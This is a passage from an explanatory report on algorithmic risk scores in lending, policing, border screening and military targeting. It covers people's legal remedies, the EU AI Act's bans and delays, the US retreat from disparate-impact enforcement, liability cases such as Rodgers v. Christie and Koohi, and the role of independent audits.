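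Boosted trees have no points to compare, so lenders that use them usually rely on a post-hoc method, with all its faults, to produce the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if the real reason was something else. Guidance like this is easy to withdraw, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation under it, so it does not depend on the circulars.

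The right to correct a credit file is probably the most practical remedy a scored person has. An applicant who finds a mistake can write to the bureau without a lawyer. The bureau normally has 30 days to check with the company that reported the item, and it must delete anything it cannot verify. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports with help and disputed apparent errors. About one in five got a correction to at least one report, and about one in 20 saw their score rise enough to qualify for a cheaper class of loan.

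A dispute can correct only the facts in the bureau's file. If the file is accurate but the model still overestimates someone's risk, as the fintech platform's model did for women, the bureau has nothing to correct. A successful dispute also doesn't reopen the refused application, so the person has to apply again.

### A driver or passenger flagged at the border

The Border Patrol does not notify American drivers whom its software flags. Alek Schott had to sue to learn part of why deputies had stopped him. If the deputies had found drugs, he could have asked a judge to exclude them as evidence, but they found nothing, so there was no criminal case in which to do so.

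The flag is also almost irrelevant to whether a traffic stop is legal. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop is lawful if the driver committed a violation, whatever the officer's motive. A driver who was flagged for no good reason and then drifted over a lane marking therefore has little basis for challenging the stop in court. This is why the Schott verdict depended on the stated violation and not on the software.

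Air travellers who are repeatedly stopped or refused boarding can apply to a redress programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, but for years it would not confirm whether someone was on the No Fly List. Analysts compile that list by predicting who is a threat. No score is known to be involved, but applicants face the same problem as people who are scored. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon found the procedure unconstitutional because people could not answer reasons they had never seen. The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list, and sometimes gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the revised procedure in 2019.

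European police compare air passengers' booking data with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. When officers reviewed the matches from 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five in six people had been flagged wrongly. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU barred the use of self-learning systems that change the criteria on their own. One reason was that nobody might then be able to explain why a passenger had been flagged, which would leave the passenger without an effective remedy. If a passenger sues, the court hearing the case must be able to examine the criteria. The passenger need not be shown them at the earlier, administrative stage, which helps keep them secret from smugglers.

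### A name on a target list

Someone on a military target list has no comparable way to find out about the listing or contest it. The closest thing to a test case involved Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included interviewing militants. Leaked documents published in 2015 described SKYNET, an American programme that analysed the travel and calls of phone users in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers. The programme had picked out Zaidan, and the documents labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies.

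In 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria, sued to have their names removed from any US list of people to be killed. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim the next year because nothing showed that being flagged by SKYNET had put him on such a list. Kareem's claim survived at first because he was a US citizen. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, and the judge dismissed his claim too. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case on the different ground that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him.

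He could hardly have shown it without the records the government was withholding. A refused borrower in much the same position in Germany now gets a presumption in their favor. A presumption would be harder to justify in his case, because several air forces were bombing Syria at the time, and a real militant could learn from the government's answer that he was being hunted.

Relatives of the dead can ask for an investigation or compensation. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that an independent inquiry should follow each targeted killing and examine whether the army had identified the right person. If Abraham's sources are right that the army skipped even its routine check for low-ranking suspects marked by Lavender, such inquiries would have had little evidence to examine.

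The US military can pay the families of civilians it has killed or injured, without admitting fault. It decides whether to pay, and must first accept that the person was a civilian. It refused to accept this for Barakat and the two men who died in the strike on his vehicle in Syria. A payment does not give the family a right to know how the military chose the target. A family that asked whether software had played a part might learn, as Airwars did, that the military itself could not tell.

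## Who regulates these systems, and who answers for a wrong score?

People cannot contest a score they never learn about, and one successful complaint seldom changes the model for anyone else. Regulators can act earlier. They can ban some uses, require tests before others, and inspect records that no applicant or defendant will ever see. What they do in practice varies widely:

| Use | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
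|---|---|---|
| Police scores for individuals, EU | Some designs banned; makers and users of the rest must test and supervise them | Ban in force, other duties due in December 2027 |
| Credit scores, EU | Testing, documentation, human oversight | Due in December 2027 |
| Lending models, US | No intentional discrimination; reasons for a refusal | Federal agencies have dropped claims based on effects alone, but some states still bring them |
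| Police scores, US | Depend on the city or state | No general federal law |
| Target selection, US military | Verify targets; stop unlawful attacks | No public rule suspends software after a grave error |

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the software as well as decisions made with it. Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to judge aspects of a person such as their behaviour, finances or movements.

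According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, police may not, for example, predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high rating is also likely to be illegal.

The word "solely" limits the ban. The ban does not apply when software supports a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Other information may also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission wants it to be substantial, so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding one token fact.

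The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists further exclusions, including forecasts about places. PredPol's boxes would therefore be legal. A tool like the PSA, which courts use after an arrest and which draws on a criminal record, would probably also be legal, with conditions. The legality of Chicago's first list is more doubtful because it ranked people largely by their links to murder victims, which resembles the Commission's example of the children. The ban can also apply to a bank when it screens customers for money laundering as the law requires.

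A separate ban covers "social scoring", which includes treating people badly because of data from an unrelated part of their lives. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, but a credit agency that judged home loan applicants by unrelated personal characteristics would break the rule.

Both bans have applied since February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the Commission issued its guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action. The guidelines are non-binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, so a court could read "solely" more narrowly or more broadly.

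### What the EU has postponed

Credit scores, and police tools that predict offending without relying solely on profiling, count as "high-risk" under the Act, but software that detects financial fraud does not. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can supervise it. Users must assign that supervision to trained staff with the authority to do it. The introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities and users of credit scores must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system.

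These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The delay covers credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

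The same regulation now lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot compare its error rates for different ethnic groups.

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Software sold for both military and police use must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission has not explained where law enforcement ends and national security begins. That boundary could determine whether the Act covers a counter-terrorism score.

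National constitutions can also limit these systems. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link and search their databases automatically to prevent crimes. Police in Hesse were using a Palantir platform for this thousands of times a year. The court did not ban such analysis, but it reasoned that linking files collected for different purposes can reveal new things about people, including witnesses and victims who are not suspected of anything.

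The court therefore required stronger justification when police use more data or more powerful methods. For the most intrusive searches, police must have specific grounds to expect a danger to something as important as life or liberty. Self-learning software needs extra safeguards, partly because officers may be unable to trace how it reached its results. Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse could apply its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. Unlike the AI Act, the ruling also covers simple database software.

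### The effects test in American lending

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Discrimination law has been the main federal limit on lenders' models, and for decades it covered unintended effects as well as deliberate bias.

The idea that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones and did not measure whether anyone could do the work. The court held that they were illegal, whatever the company's intentions.

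Congress extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to race in 1976, and a Senate report on the bill invited courts and agencies to follow the "effects test" from *Griggs*. The next year, the Federal Reserve wrote the test into Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the regulation's later official commentary, neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be open to challenge, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

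A claim of this kind, called disparate impact, has three steps. The challenger first shows that a practice harms a protected group more than others. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less harmful practice that would serve the need as well. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and an equally accurate model would approve 60% and 52%. The lender would struggle to defend using the first model. Researchers often find many models of similar accuracy, so someone challenging an algorithm could have a good chance of finding a less harmful alternative.

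The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a final rule published in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not recognise the test. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including deliberately using another fact as a stand-in for race.

The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the credit law, which only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race and other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, forbids practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase in 2015 when it allowed disparate-impact claims over housing. The Bureau considers a committee report too weak a basis for adding a test the text does not mention. It also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will take race into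 account when they design their policies, or avoid new methods that could widen access to credit.

The change follows an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some pointed to a clause that makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answered that the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent. Critics also noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to deliberate discrimination. They objected that intent is hard to prove, especially with automated models. A developer may fit a model to past loans without intending, or even knowing, that it treats two groups differently.

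The argument from the text is serious, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act allows such claims, and two more have assumed that it does. The Bureau cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision, for the principle that a statute has a single best meaning. Under the same decision, judges determine that meaning, so they can reject the Bureau's reading.

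Two lawsuits ask them to do so. One is before a federal court in the District of Columbia, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other in Boston's federal district court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

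The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, also removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August 2025, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The CFPB had stopped using the theory in its inspections before its rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

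On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would bring no more disparate impact claims. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called them "nearly impossible to square with our colorblind Constitution" in the announcement. He argued that they push businesses to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The commission will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It also changed the compliance terms of three earlier settlements, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports.

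In 2022, the FTC used its powers against unfair practices to accuse the car dealer Passport Automotive of charging Black and Latino customers more for financing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* gives this as an example of the cases the FTC will no longer bring on the basis of disparate impact.

Mortgage applicants lose least from these changes, because they can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. People who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans depend more on state law.

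### What states and cities still do

The FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* acknowledges that the agency's withdrawal does not override state or local law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. One input to its model was the share of a college's former students who defaulted on their loans, so two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different scores if they had attended different colleges. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to test them and to adopt written rules for their use. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

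An intent standard would have made that case much harder to bring, because a college's default rate may help predict repayment and a lender could choose it for that reason alone.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, including loans, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. Lawmakers delayed it, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them correct wrong data or ask for a human review.

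Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021. The Santa Cruz city council may still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the technology will not perpetuate bias. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software, whereas in most places critics have to show harm.

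Under a city ban, a police force can still return to an ordinary hot-spot map, which can produce the same feedback loop. City bans also do not bind federal agencies such as the Border Patrol. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects, but they run those checks themselves, and their own officials can grant waivers.

### Before and after a strike

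The law of war applies whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. Armies must take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military and to limit civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual sets no percentage, so it does not settle how high a score would have to be to overcome that presumption, or whether a score alone could ever be enough.

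Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, was written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Maven helps to choose targets but does not fire weapons, so the special review the directive requires for some weapons does not clearly apply to it. Hudson reports that a defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development.

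Hudson thinks the bill does too little and proposes a "civilian stop rule". He bases it on the error budget, a software engineering practice in which a team stops releasing new features once a service has failed too often. Under the proposed rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the targeting software in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. The military would also have to explain publicly what part the software played. The Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when serious concerns arise.

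A commander might object that suspending Maven during a war could leave troops exposed or send analysts back to slower methods that also miss things. A narrower rule could partly address this objection by suspending Maven only for the kind of mission in which the error occurred, such as planned strikes on buildings.

After a strike, the military usually investigates itself. It holds the target files and the software's records, and it decides what to publish. After Minab, the UN fact-finding mission could publish its own conclusions but could not make the Pentagon hand over evidence. Congress can demand records and withhold funding. The International Criminal Court ordinarily has no jurisdiction over the case, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

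### Vendor, buyer and operator

When a score contributes to a death, the tool's maker can say it only supplied information, the agency can say it followed the law, and the operator can say the tool was approved. A New Jersey case shows how this can leave nobody liable.

In 2017 Christian Rodgers was shot dead, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier. The state had recently adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Rodgers's mother sued the tool's developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, arguing that it was a defective product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim. It held that the PSA was not a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and it consisted of information and guidance.

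She also could not recover damages from the judge who released the man, because American judges are immune from such claims over their decisions. One murder does not show the score was wrong, since some people whose risk is truly low will still commit crimes. But the ruling meant the foundation did not have to defend the tool's accuracy in court.

Military contractors have stronger protection from lawsuits. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected both claims, because US law bars lawsuits against the government over combat and the judges extended that bar to the contractors.

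The Navy's inquiry had found that Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. That finding attributed the mistake to the operators, but they did not have to pay compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. A family from Minab that sued Palantir in an American court would probably face the same obstacle as the Aegis plaintiffs.

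Lending law assigns responsibility more clearly. A lender must give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal even if it bought the model, so it has an incentive to demand documentation and test results before signing a contract.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person whose only harm is being refused a loan because of a defective credit score can't claim under it. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

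### What an audit needs

An audit can find errors before anyone sues over them. The auditor needs the inputs and score for everyone scored, including people below the threshold, and a reliable record of what happened to them. Explaining an error also requires access to the model, as with COMPAS. Trade secrecy can block that access, so Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposes impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a model fails for some group may be the only person able to tell a regulator where to look.

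A legal duty to audit achieves little if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because an employer may decide that its tool is not covered and does not have to publish that decision.

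The power to publish audit results seems to matter a great deal. The clearest evidence comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. After a 2018 audit named three companies whose products often failed on darker-skinned women, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the products again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for those women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. The companies were not chosen at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

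Public bodies have also acted on critical audits. In 2019 Los Angeles police ended LASER, a programme that scored individuals, weeks after a critical review by the inspector general. In the Netherlands, the probation service used a reoffending score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The investigators also found that the tool relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discrimination. The justice ministry told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it.

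Researchers had already published a validation study of OxRec on Dutch offenders, and the European Commission cited the study in its AI Act guidelines. Such a study tests a formula on one set of records at one time. Only an inspection of the tool in daily use found the faults, and it took a ministry with authority over the probation service to act on them.
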